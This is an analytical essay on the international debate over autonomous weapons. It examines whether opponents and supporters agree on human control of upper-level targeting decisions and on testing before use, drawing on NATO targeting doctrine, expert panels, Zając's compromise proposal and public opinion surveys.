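# Where opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons agree: human decisions in upper-level targeting, and testing before use

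## The dispute over autonomous weapons and the stages of a targeting decision

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Such weapons have existed for decades. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the US Navy's Phalanx gun as the best-known example. Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. It is used against missiles and aircraft, mostly in places without civilians. Machine learning is now extending automatic recognition to more kinds of target in more kinds of surroundings. Since 2014, states have argued over what limits to set, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental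 Experts (GGE) discusses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" and decides by consensus.

Opponents and supporters of these weapons nonetheless seem to agree that people should keep the early, upper-level decisions about whom and what to attack, and that no armed force should use a system until testing has shown that it can meet operational, legal and ethical requirements. Both views may be too easy to accept. How much anyone gives up by accepting the first depends on which decisions count as upper-level, which depends on what it means for a weapon to "select" a target.

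### What "select" means

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words, and the draft before the GGE in June 2026 adds "identify" to "select" and "engage". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and point out that critics of the weapons rely on it as readily as governments do.

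"Engage" simply means using force, but "select" is harder to define. Suppose an operator sends a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain type in a certain area. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description, the target profile, and attacks what matches. The operator chose the category of target, and the weapon chose the particular object and when to attack it. Sari observes that if selecting covers both choices, no weapon selects its targets entirely by itself. If it covers only the weapon's choice, selection is fully automatic, but only because the definition leaves out the operator's contribution.

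The ambiguity has legal consequences. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari reads this duty as applying to the particular object being attacked. A planner may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

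Adding "identify" has not cleared this up. Sari finds at least five uses of the word in the GGE's debates: detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the one intended target, matching it to a profile, writing the profile in advance, and classifying the object under the law. He would go back to two verbs, read "select" broadly, and ask which tasks people perform before a given weapon is activated and which the machine performs afterwards. That question is more useful than whether a weapon is autonomous, and the radar example below is organized around it.

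Some find the standard definition far too wide. Lundgren and Wood read it as covering anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. Sari excludes mines, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't choose among possible targets. But narrower definitions can settle the argument in advance. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had none and planned none. In 2022 two ethicists, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, proposed a definition that requires an artificial agent able to change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon as the law requires. Anyone who insists on testing before use, as both sides do, would then have to ban the whole class, so the definition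 would settle a dispute that the broad "select and engage" wording leaves open.

### The positions

The broadest demand is for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made an early case for one in 2012. They doubted that a machine could tell soldiers from civilians, read a person's intentions, or be programmed with the judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military gain. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, took up the demand, and Pakistan was among the first states to support it. Some lawyers think that no new treaty is needed. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are already unlawful because the law obliges those who fight to exercise discretion.

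Others would ban some systems and regulate the rest. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and limit the others by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a binding instrument in the same year. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for a binding duty to retain meaningful human control, under which people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. The article concedes that the military value of autonomy makes such a duty hard to negotiate, but argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. Many campaigners who began with a total ban now support a scheme of this kind. Supporters of a total ban and of a partial one can therefore be grouped into one prohibition camp, whose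 members all want a treaty but differ over how much it should forbid.

The existing-law camp holds that present law, properly applied, is enough. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have long argued this in Geneva. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, explains the reasoning in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, which NATO's transformation command published. He argues that the law of armed conflict requires a lawful result, whether that result comes from the weapon's own abilities or from how people use it. On this view, it does not matter whether a robot could ever tell a soldier from a civilian, and "meaningful human control" adds nothing to the rules that commanders already have to follow. Yet Roorda calls the prospect of machines taking over the entire process, from formulating goals to deciding when and where to launch, "very disturbing" and unrealistic.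 So at least one opponent of new restrictions rejects the most extreme form of autonomy in upper-level targeting decisions.

### One radar, six phases

Armed forces follow a sequence called the targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's objectives to an attack and its results. The current edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), describes selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. Roorda goes through the six phases in the 2008 edition, and Sari follows targets through the process in the current edition. In practice the phases overlap, and staff often go back a step. A hypothetical attack on an air-defence radar, using real weapons, shows who or what could decide at each point.

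Before the targeting cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the sets of targets that forces may consider. A commander who wants to go beyond them has to ask for approval. The cycle then starts from objectives. Suppose the approved sets include air defences, and the commander wants allied aircraft to be able to fly over a stretch of coast within a week. Staff translate this objective into an effect (the radars covering the coast must stop working) and into measures for judging success later. Software could model the enemy's network and predict which radars matter most, but the commander decides, within political limits, whether access to the coast is a goal worth an attack.

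The second phase is target development. Analysts locate the radar, describe it, work out what it does for the enemy and put it on a list of candidates. Colleagues check how current and credible the intelligence is. A validation board then considers whether the radar is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. If it passes, somebody nominates it (proposes it for attack) and staff rank it against other targets. Machines already do parts of this. Project Maven, a US defence programme, applies image recognition to video and satellite pictures. Other tools match signals to known equipment or cross-check one source against another. Sari thinks checking the intelligence will be harder to automate, because its credibility usually has to be judged qualitatively. He knows of no system that runs the whole selection process.

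Roorda distinguishes a specific target, which staff have developed and validated individually, from a target that belongs to an approved set but that nobody has yet located. At this point the radar may be a known installation on a known hill, or the analysts may know only that the enemy has several mobile radars of this model somewhere along the coast.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners compare ways of producing the effect, with or without force. They drop any weapon likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and look for the option that keeps such harm lowest. Autonomous weapons go through the same comparison. For the radar on the hill, the planners might pick an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's own emissions. For the mobile radars, they might pick the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which circles over an area until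 it finds something to hit. Software can pair weapons with targets and estimate blast damage, but somebody still has to judge whether the estimates hold for this coast and this weapon. Without test results from comparable conditions, they can only guess, so planners need testing to have been done by this stage, well before anyone fires.

The fourth phase is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. The commander approves the prioritised list and assigns the task to a unit, with limits that depend on how much the commander trusts that unit. Roorda describes the step as "a conscious decision to use a particular capability on a particular target". That is true for the radar on the hill, but with the Harpy the commander approves a kind of radar, an area and a period of time rather than a particular radar. Software could recommend which weapon to use for the task. It could in principle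 make the assignment too, since Sari thinks people could hand each selection task in the cycle to a machine.

Mission planning and execution make up the fifth phase. The unit first repeats the earlier steps on a smaller scale, refining the target data, studying the movements of civilians nearby and choosing a time and direction of attack. For targets that appear during operations, it then works through a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (the 2021 edition inserts "exploit" before "assess"). Finding means detecting a candidate, fixing means establishing where and what it is, and tracking means continuing to follow it. At the "target" step, an officer with the necessary authority checks the expected civilian damage and the rules of engagement, then approves the strike. This is the engagement level, where the two kinds of radar attack differ most.

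The crew that fires a missile at the radar on the hill has already chosen that radar and confirms that it is the right one. The missile's seeker improves the aim but doesn't choose among targets, so many delegations in Geneva don't count such missiles as autonomous weapons. The Harpy flies to its area, circles, listens for emissions and compares each with a library of known hostile radars. It dives when it finds a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The machine finds, fixes and engages the target, and the match replaces the officer's approval. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, which signals belong in the library and how close a match has to be.

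Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Roorda focuses on the last moment at which anyone can influence the outcome, which for a weapon like the Harpy is the launch. The person who launches it needs to know the situation, how it may change, how the weapon is expected to behave, how good the intelligence is and what the rules require. If in doubt, that person can shrink the area, shorten the time or call off the attack. The ICRC also wants the operator to complete the verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible, because the duty concerns a particular radar and at launch nobody knows which radar that will be. He also argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a block of flats. He therefore concludes that part of the duty passes to the machine.

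Roorda's remedy looks adequate over bare ground with few signals, but much weaker over a town. However, the two accounts differ only about individual objects. In both, people decide that hostile radars, as a class, may be attacked.

The division of decisions between operator and machine can also change without any change to the weapon. The SPICE-250 is a guided munition with automatic target recognition. Its maker, Rafael, lets users set their own rules on whether it may strike something else when it cannot find its assigned target. Sari imagines delegating more to a weapon of this type, which would search for both air-defence systems and artillery pieces, rank what it finds and divide its attacks among them.

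The sixth phase is assessment, which determines whether the strike destroyed the radar or the crew merely switched it off. Machines are well suited to comparing images and monitoring signals. The finding goes back to the people who set the objectives, and they decide whether to attack again. If software ordered the second strike based on its own finding, it would in effect have nominated and approved a target, which is a bigger step than automating a damage report.

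### What "upper-level" can mean

People who want humans in charge at the top sometimes mean strategic decisions, such as going to war or using nuclear weapons. These decisions lie outside the targeting cycle in the radar example. AJP-3.9 covers joint targeting under political direction and excludes non-conventional weapons. Two people can agree that only a head of government may order a nuclear strike and still disagree about who may nominate a radar as a target.

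Human control can also mean setting target categories and rules: which sets of targets the council approves, what goes on the no-strike list, what a profile contains, and how certain a match must be. Supporters of autonomous weapons concede almost nothing by accepting human control in this sense. According to Sari, the widespread working assumption is that such weapons do not define their own target sets, so a Harpy with a library written by people already satisfies the demand.

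The most demanding meaning is that people nominate and approve individual targets. If this applied to every attack, it would rule out sending a Harpy after radars that nobody has located, and a supporter who accepted it would give up much of the weapon's value. The Harpy would still be allowed if the requirement covered only the target lists that a headquarters draws up, though the requirement would then affect the software that helps fill those lists. Here, "upper-level targeting" means the decisions made before an attack is launched, from setting objectives and permitted kinds of target to developing, nominating and approving targets. Evidence about war and nuclear weapons should be treated separately, and a statement about categories of target should not be taken as one about nominating individual targets.

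Most of the automation in these earlier decisions comes from decision-support systems, software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Such a system produces an assessment, a ranking or an alert but applies no force itself, and at least one person stands between its output and an attack. Examples include Maven and Habsora, the second of which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, delivers the force, and the law on weapons applies to it directly.

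A munition in flight also lacks the computing power, time and many sources of intelligence available to a headquarters, and relies on its own sensors and a limited processor. Sari therefore expects autonomous weapons to stay near the end of the targeting cycle for the foreseeable future. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that forces in Libya reportedly used in 2020 and that a UN panel credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the weapon carried out target development, quality control or validation on board.

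The first supposed agreement is therefore harder to check than it seems. The Geneva talks cover weapons that select and engage targets, but not software that proposes targets. *Stepping back from the brink* explicitly leaves aside autonomy in the earlier stages of targeting. A delegate who calls for human control in Geneva may have no settled view on software that proposes targets, or may be content with it.

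A person may formally approve a target but contribute little to the decision, as when software proposes the radar and an officer approves it in a few seconds. Sari warns that some tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the machine proposes. He also describes an objection to defining "selecting" a target as giving final approval: under that definition, a system would not count as an autonomous weapon even if a person merely rubber-stamped its choices.

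### What will count as agreement

The two sides sometimes agree only in wording. Roorda quotes with approval a statement by Article 36, a British campaign group, that control over the use of weapons is fundamental to governing force. But Article 36 wants new law to secure that control, while Roorda concludes that existing law and ordinary military procedure already secure it. Shared use of the phrase "select and engage" is also an unreliable sign of agreement. At the GGE's first session of 2025, some delegations wanted a broad definition to avoid leaving any weapon out, and others wanted a narrower one to exclude weapons that they regard as lawful and already use.

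A shared requirement for testing is useful even when people hold it for different reasons. An officer may insist on testing because an unreliable weapon endangers friendly troops and wastes the mission, while a humanitarian lawyer may insist on it because the weapon endangers civilians. Both would refuse an untested Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. But they agree only as long as their reasons lead to the same tests, and they may disagree about a weapon that hits radars reliably but has never been tested near houses.

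The strongest evidence that opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons agree is that they reach the same verdict on a concrete case. For example, a commander might want to send a Harpy that has been tested only in a desert over a coast with fishing villages for two hours. If an opponent and a supporter both reject this attack, they agree about it, whatever they think of a treaty. But the case must be one on which they could have disagreed. Roorda clearly rejects a targeting process with no people in it, but this is weaker evidence of agreement because hardly anyone defends such a process.

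## Joint statements, panels and exercises among experts who disagree

In 2019, seven experts with opposed views on autonomous weapons wrote a joint plan for regulating them. One was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who believes that machines could eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do and save civilian lives by making fewer mistakes. Another was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has worked for a ban. The others were Leslie Kaelbling, Dorsa Sadigh, Bart Selman, Toby Walsh and Paul Scharre, who co-edited the NATO volume that contains Roorda's chapter. Georgia Tech's robot laboratory put the text online in September as a "roadmapping exercise", and a version for general readers, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, followed in October.

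The group began by writing that lethal autonomous weapons raise legal, ethical, moral and strategic problems, but that artificial intelligence could also improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to non-combatants. Russell, an opponent of autonomous weapons, could agree to the second point without accepting a weapon that attacks by itself, because "artificial intelligence" includes software that warns a pilot about a school next to the target.

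Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, calls the roadmap a "minimal compromise solution" and compares it with the ICRC's 2021 recommendations and a stricter list of his own. He thinks all three would restrict the most controversial uses of autonomous weapons while still allowing research on legal compliance and use in places with few civilians. Allowing such research makes most sense if weapons must be shown to comply with the law before wider use, so the compromise gives some indirect support to the demand for testing. It gives much weaker support to human decisions in upper-level targeting, because a rule about where a weapon may be used doesn't settle who nominates or approves the targets.

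The compromise did not end the dispute among its signatories. Russell's later account of the campaign for a ban, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the early talks in Geneva came to focus on weapons that might hit civilians by accident. He now thinks this focus was a strategic mistake. Testing reduces accidents better than it reduces other problems, so an opponent with other worries can agree that untested weapons should not be used and still object to weapons that pass the tests.

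Other groups have found common ground by setting aside whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. *The Canberra Working Group* (2020) takes no position on that question and instead offers guiding principles for developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies. Its opening principle is that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and that human operators are responsible for complying with it and cannot delegate that responsibility. Both camps can accept this, but it concerns who is responsible for an attack. A commander could be fully responsible after merely rubber-stamping a target that software had proposed. The principle therefore supports neither of the two supposed agreements directly, though anyone responsible for a weapon's behaviour has a good reason to want it tested.

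A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018), a Washington think tank, proposed starting instead by asking which decisions in war people should make even if machines could make them. People in both camps could accept that question, but they would probably disagree about which decisions to list.

### Two panels rank the options for one attack

Researchers at Delft University of Technology asked experts on autonomous systems to judge a concrete case. They invited 33 people, and 14 took part, in online sessions of six and eight. Most worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence or in research, policy or industry. About a fifth were military personnel, and the published percentages imply that only one participant came from a non-governmental organisation. Two participants did not complete the questionnaires at the right time, which left twelve usable sets of answers.

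In the ambush case, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised bombs while an armed drone protects them from overhead. The drone carries air-to-ground missiles and can recognise faces, people, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers. The researchers offered five ways the drone could respond and a sixth answer, that none of the five was acceptable.

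The procedure came from value deliberation, a method in which people discuss the values at stake before they argue about solutions. The participants received the scenario three days before the session. Each wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each of the six responses and ranked the responses. During the session they chose relevant values from a list of sixteen, noted whether each response promoted or threatened them, discussed their choices and ranked the responses again. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each response points according to its place in each person's ranking. In this case, the response with the lowest total was the most acceptable.

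| Answer | Place before discussion | Place after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| The drone recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| The drone also identifies three people by their faces as members of an enemy group, with 99% confidence, and asks the commander's permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
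| The drone recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| The drone also identifies the three people by their faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Both times, the panels preferred a drone that asks permission to one that attacks on its own. They ranked "none of these is acceptable" last, but that does not mean they approved of automatic attack. The list included a drone that only gives a warning, so someone who rejects all autonomous weapons could accept that drone and still rank "none" last. A combined ranking also does not show which options each person found acceptable. Two people can rank the answers in the same order even if one finds the first four acceptable and the other only the first.

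Views hardly changed after the discussion, with only the two forms of automatic attack swapping places in the ranking. Some participants said they had deliberately changed their order, but most said they had not, or had not meant to. One reported that the discussion had changed how she read the responses. The researchers suspect that others shifted without noticing. That is possible, but in a group of twelve, a few people could cause such a swap by being unsure how to order two responses they disliked about equally. The researchers applied no statistical test and had no comparison group that ranked the responses twice without a discussion.

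Military participants without training in computer vision thought the 99% figure made the drone more reliable, but a computer vision specialist thought 99% was too uncertain and that the addition made the system harder to understand. The scenario did not explain where the number came from. If it meant one false match in every hundred faces, a drone watching a road used by a thousand villagers would wrongly identify about ten of them as enemies. The error rate would also depend on the light, the distance and the people whose faces the developers had used for testing. An officer and a specialist could both insist on thorough testing and still disagree about whether the same result showed that the drone was reliable.

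The participants considered eight values most relevant: reliability, predictability, safety, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, explainability and meaningful human control. The disadvantages they listed included false identifications and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. These answers are consistent with the demand for testing before use, but nobody asked the participants whether they would ever deploy an untested drone. One participant argued that an AI system can make fewer errors than people do. On that view, a test should compare the machine with a human doing the same job, and a machine with a known error rate might pass.

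The exercise is less informative about upper-level targeting. Before the drone took off, somebody had decided that this group was an enemy, collected its members' faces, loaded them into the software and armed the aircraft. The scenario treats those decisions as settled, and all five responses concern what happens after the drone detects movement. In the original method, participants help to write the responses, but here the researchers wrote them in advance, so nobody could add one about who chooses the faces. A military participant came closest to the subject, saying that people need to understand the strategy and context of a mission, and the effect of their own presence, before choosing which technology to use. This is an argument for human judgement in planning, but only one participant made it.

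The researchers doubted that their method could reconcile the two sides. They found specialists' opinions too far apart for a discussion of values to produce mutual understanding of the arguments for and against deployment, although participants learned more about one another's views. They still proposed holding similar online sessions before GGE meetings so that people outside the delegations could contribute.

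### Twelve experts compare eight machines

Experts may also agree about a weapon but disagree about what matters in it. To investigate this, researchers from TNO (a Dutch research institute), UNSW Canberra and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group asked specialists what they mean by "meaningful human control". Between March and May 2024 they separately interviewed twelve experts from the Netherlands and Australia for two hours each, all with more than ten years' experience. Four worked in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

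The interviewers used the repertory grid technique, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 to study how people see the world. They showed each expert three systems at a time and asked which two belonged together and what set the third apart. The answer gives a contrast in the expert's own words. An expert might, for instance, pair two weapons because an operator can recall them but not the third. Repeating this with other sets of three builds a table of systems and contrasts. The method gives experts more freedom than a questionnaire does, and the researchers can still analyse the results statistically.

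The experts compared eight systems, ranging from an ordinary car to a Reaper drone with two remote operators. They tended to see some of the systems as more alike than others, but gave very different reasons. They contrasted the systems by autonomy, moral sensitivity, destructiveness and how people and machines interact. The researchers turned these contrasts into a common vocabulary and a map of design choices.

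The variety of reasons could be a practical problem for testing. If one expert thinks control depends on being able to stop a weapon, and another thinks it depends on predicting what the weapon will do, the first will want to test the communications link and the second will want trials in many kinds of terrain. Both could still sign a sentence requiring tests for meaningful human control. But the researchers did not set out to find a minimum standard of testing, and they picked their experts for their disciplines, not for their positions on a ban. The study therefore supports neither supposed agreement, though it does show how people could agree on wording while disagreeing about what it requires.

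Two of the eight systems raise doubts about whether human control at the upper level would satisfy opponents. One is a loitering munition, much like the Harpy, that hunts radars and has no link to its operator after take-off. The other is a hypothetical miniature drone that kills people. A person uploads a picture of the target's face, and the drone flies off, scans faces and attacks when it finds a match.

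A person has chosen a type of target for the radar-hunting drone but one individual for the miniature drone, which therefore meets even the demand that people nominate and approve each target. The ICRC would still prohibit the miniature drone because it attacks people. Opponents may well want people to nominate targets, but many of them would not consider this enough.

### Who takes part, and who writes the summary

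Who attends such meetings depends on who is invited and who accepts. More than half of those whom the Delft researchers approached did not take part. They may simply have been busy, but the firmest opponents of autonomous weapons have the least reason to spend an afternoon ranking ways to use a weapon they think nobody should have. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public opinion in nine countries, measures this kind of opposition separately from worries about performance or civilian harm. One of its statements is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who holds that view on principle won't change it because of a good test result. At the other extreme, a government that wants no new limits may see little to gain from a meeting meant to identify them.

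Campaigners for a ban have joined discussions with people who don't share their aims. Mary Wareham, global coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, took part in a CNAS working group on the opportunities and challenges of autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Experts on the Future of Autonomous Weapons* prints their separate answers to a question about what progress they hoped for at the United Nations, so readers can see any differences that a joint statement would hide. Writers from Brazil, India and the United States likewise debated the issue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*.

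A conference at Chatham House, the London policy institute, led to a dispute about how to report it. Nobel Peace laureate Jody Williams, roboticist Noel Sharkey and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and activists from six organisations attended. Scharre and another commentator then published their reflections, and the Campaign replied in public to make sure that nobody played down its main concerns. If the organisers had issued a list of points of agreement, the Campaign's attendance would not have shown that it accepted them.

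The wording of a joint text needs similar caution because its signers look for phrases they can all accept. For example, they can agree to "appropriate human involvement" more easily than to a rule that an officer must examine every target for ten minutes.

One advantage of these small meetings over formal diplomacy is that a closed discussion or a ranking exercise can get people to discuss particular weapons and uses without first having to declare for or against a treaty. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments weigh many considerations in forming their positions but rarely express them in multilateral talks. The debate can then look like a simple choice for or against negotiating a binding treaty, although states share some common ground.

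### A compromise that includes both points

The proposal that comes closest to combining the two supposed agreements has a single author, Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences. He opposes a general ban and thinks campaigners have wasted years on it. Instead, he proposes measures that he expects nearly everyone to accept. States would ban nuclear-armed autonomous weapons and keep autonomous weapons from non-state groups. They would also adopt moratoria, renewable every few years, on weapons that target people, very small weapons, automating higher command posts, and weapons that learn during combat.

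The moratorium on automating command posts concerns the upper level. According to Zając, the whole dispute is about decisions that an individual infantryman or fighter pilot would make. Officers from roughly company level upward would keep their jobs, including tasks such as drafting local rules of engagement. He argues that keeping people in these posts limits the damage one machine could do, that the work requires a general intelligence he expected machines to lack for some time, and that armed forces have little wish to automate it. The second and third reasons are forecasts from 2022, and the case for the moratorium would be weaker if they proved wrong. Zając makes an exception to the third for a future in which swarms of indiscriminate weapons offered a decisive advantage.

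Zając's moratorium could also protect an officer's position without protecting the officer's decisions. If software proposes a hundred targets and an officer quickly approves the list, nobody has automated the officer's position, so the moratorium could allow this arrangement. His proposal supports human control over command and rules, but it does not require a person to choose every target. Under his moratorium on attacking people, an autonomous weapon could strike targets that a commander had marked, as well as tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature. He mentions the Harpy as early evidence that a weapon of this sort can be selective.

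Zając is stricter about testing. A weapon that rewrites its own algorithms after each battle might fight better, but it might also behave in ways that nobody had checked against the law. He would forbid learning in combat until engineers can explain what a system is doing in real time. He concedes that a long war would pressure armies to break this rule and that outsiders would struggle to catch them. He also thinks no one can know today whether machines will ever meet the hardest legal requirements, so he prefers moratoria to permanent bans and would prohibit the uses in question until somebody demonstrates that the machines comply.

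He predicts that nearly everyone would accept the list, but he did not put it to a panel. He expects some resistance from supporters of a ban, who might withhold their agreement to get stricter rules. He considers this immoral, because an unregulated arms race would do far more damage than restricted use against military equipment. A campaigner who agreed with every item could still oppose signing the list, arguing that governments would feel less pressure to negotiate the hard measures once they had signed the easy ones.

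Zając also allows an exception to the testing requirement. If autonomous weapons came to dominate some kinds of battle before anyone could make them comply with the law, he would have states build and field them anyway, but promise not to use them first, as some nuclear powers have promised with their own weapons. He hopes that nobody would ever use them. But a state attacked with such weapons could use its own in response without breaking its promise, and it would then be fighting with machines it already knew to be unlawful in ordinary use.

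## Surveys of officers, AI researchers and the public

The Delft panels and the Dutch and Australian interviews involved about a dozen people each. Surveys reach many more, but respondents usually read only a sentence or two before answering, and their answers depend heavily on what those sentences leave out.

*Beyond Killer Robots*, by Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch, reports the largest survey considered here. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses are lethal and three are not, and each group includes one decision-support use, one that keeps a human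 "in the loop" and one that is fully autonomous.

| Use of AI | Type | Average of the nine countries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.27 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
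| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.05 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
| A defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

The averages count each country equally. Every national figure except the British rating of the automatic defence system is above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (The article misstates the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.)

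Identifying targets for air strikes is the use closest to target nomination. It scored about as well as drones that jam enemy communications, and very slightly better in Germany, Spain and Taiwan. This suggests that the public does not want to keep machines out of early decisions about whom and what to attack. Support fell much more when software did the attacking. The average was 0.4 points lower for the autonomous use than for the human-in-the-loop use when the uses were lethal, and only 0.05 points lower when they were non-lethal.

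The public seems more comfortable with AI in target selection than in the attack itself, which is nearly the reverse of the first supposed agreement. But the two lethal uses differ in more than their place in the targeting cycle. The software that identifies targets assists people, and the words "potential" and "future" suggest that somebody will check its output, while the defence system acts on its own. None of the six uses involves software both drawing up and approving a list of targets before an attack, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept that.

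Individual ratings also varied considerably around the averages. American ratings of target identification averaged 4.85 with a standard deviation of 1.77 points, so perhaps a fifth of those who answered rated it below the middle of the scale. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to skip all six questions, so the averages probably leave out some opponents.

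### Whether opponents of lethal autonomy reject the other uses

The researchers measured principled opposition with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Average agreement with the first statement was very high, from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet eight of the nine publics also rated the automatic defence system above the middle of the scale. In Spain, agreement with the first statement averaged 6.09 and the rating of the defence system averaged 4.87.

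These answers are less contradictory than they look. The question was about a defence system, and the researchers expect that more respondents would have opposed an offensive weapon. Some respondents may also think that people keep control of a defence system by deciding when and where to switch it on, as a ship's crew does with a Phalanx gun.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Taiwanese respondents agreed on average both that military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). Small differences between such averages don't mean much.

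The researchers tested whether opponents of lethal autonomy reject military AI in general by comparing people who differed in their opposition but were alike in age, sex, education, hawkishness and several other attitudes. Opposition made practically no difference to ratings of the six uses together. Respondents whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger (about 1.3 points) rated them only 0.02 points lower, and rated the automatic defence system alone 0.17 points lower. Belief in the benefits of AI for society mattered far more. Respondents whose belief was one standard deviation stronger rated the six uses 0.63 points higher and the defence system 0.74 points higher.

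The researchers did not publish a separate estimate for target identification, but their other figures allow a rough one. The difference averaged 0.08 points across the three lethal uses, or 0.24 points in total. The automatic defence system accounts for 0.17 of this, which leaves about 0.07 for the two uses in which software identifies targets or suggests attacks. That averages 0.03 to 0.04 points per use, which is negligible on a seven-point scale.

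Members of the public who object to lethal autonomy on principle are therefore almost as willing to let software look for targets as otherwise similar people who don't object. A plain comparison of opponents with everyone else could show a wider gap if opponents also tend to be doves or to doubt that AI does much good.

In early 2026 most people had apparently not connected their unease about automatic killing with other military uses of AI, such as nominating targets. Their opposition to "killer robots" is therefore poor evidence that they want humans to nominate the targets. Jungherr and his colleagues think autonomous weapons will dominate the politics of military AI only if political actors extend that unease to other uses.

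The nine countries do not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India or Turkey, where people may have had closer contact with these weapons or with the forces that use them. Comparisons between the countries are approximate, because the researchers' checks suggest that people in different countries may use the scale somewhat differently.

### Citizens and soldiers in Estonia

Qualitative research can show how people reason about autonomous weapons, which a rating from 1 to 7 cannot. *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu, compares ordinary Estonians with military experts. In 2021, Pekarev and a research group from the Estonian Military Academy held focus groups with citizens about weapons that use AI and interviewed the experts in depth, mainly about unmanned ground vehicles.

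Pekarev wanted to know how both groups distinguish human from machine decisions about life and death, whom they would hold responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, and why they consider developing such weapons acceptable or not. He also asked what makes the experts uncertain about an algorithm's reasoning. He describes the two groups' views as converging, under the heading "Unity in Uncertainty".

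People who share an uncertainty may still disagree about what to do. A soldier who can't tell why a vehicle's software chose a particular route may ask for more trials, while a citizen with the same worry may want nobody to build an armed version. Either group can include both opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons, so citizens and soldiers don't represent the two sides of the dispute. Pekarev's research questions concern machine decisions and the use of force in general, and do not separate nominating a target from attacking it.

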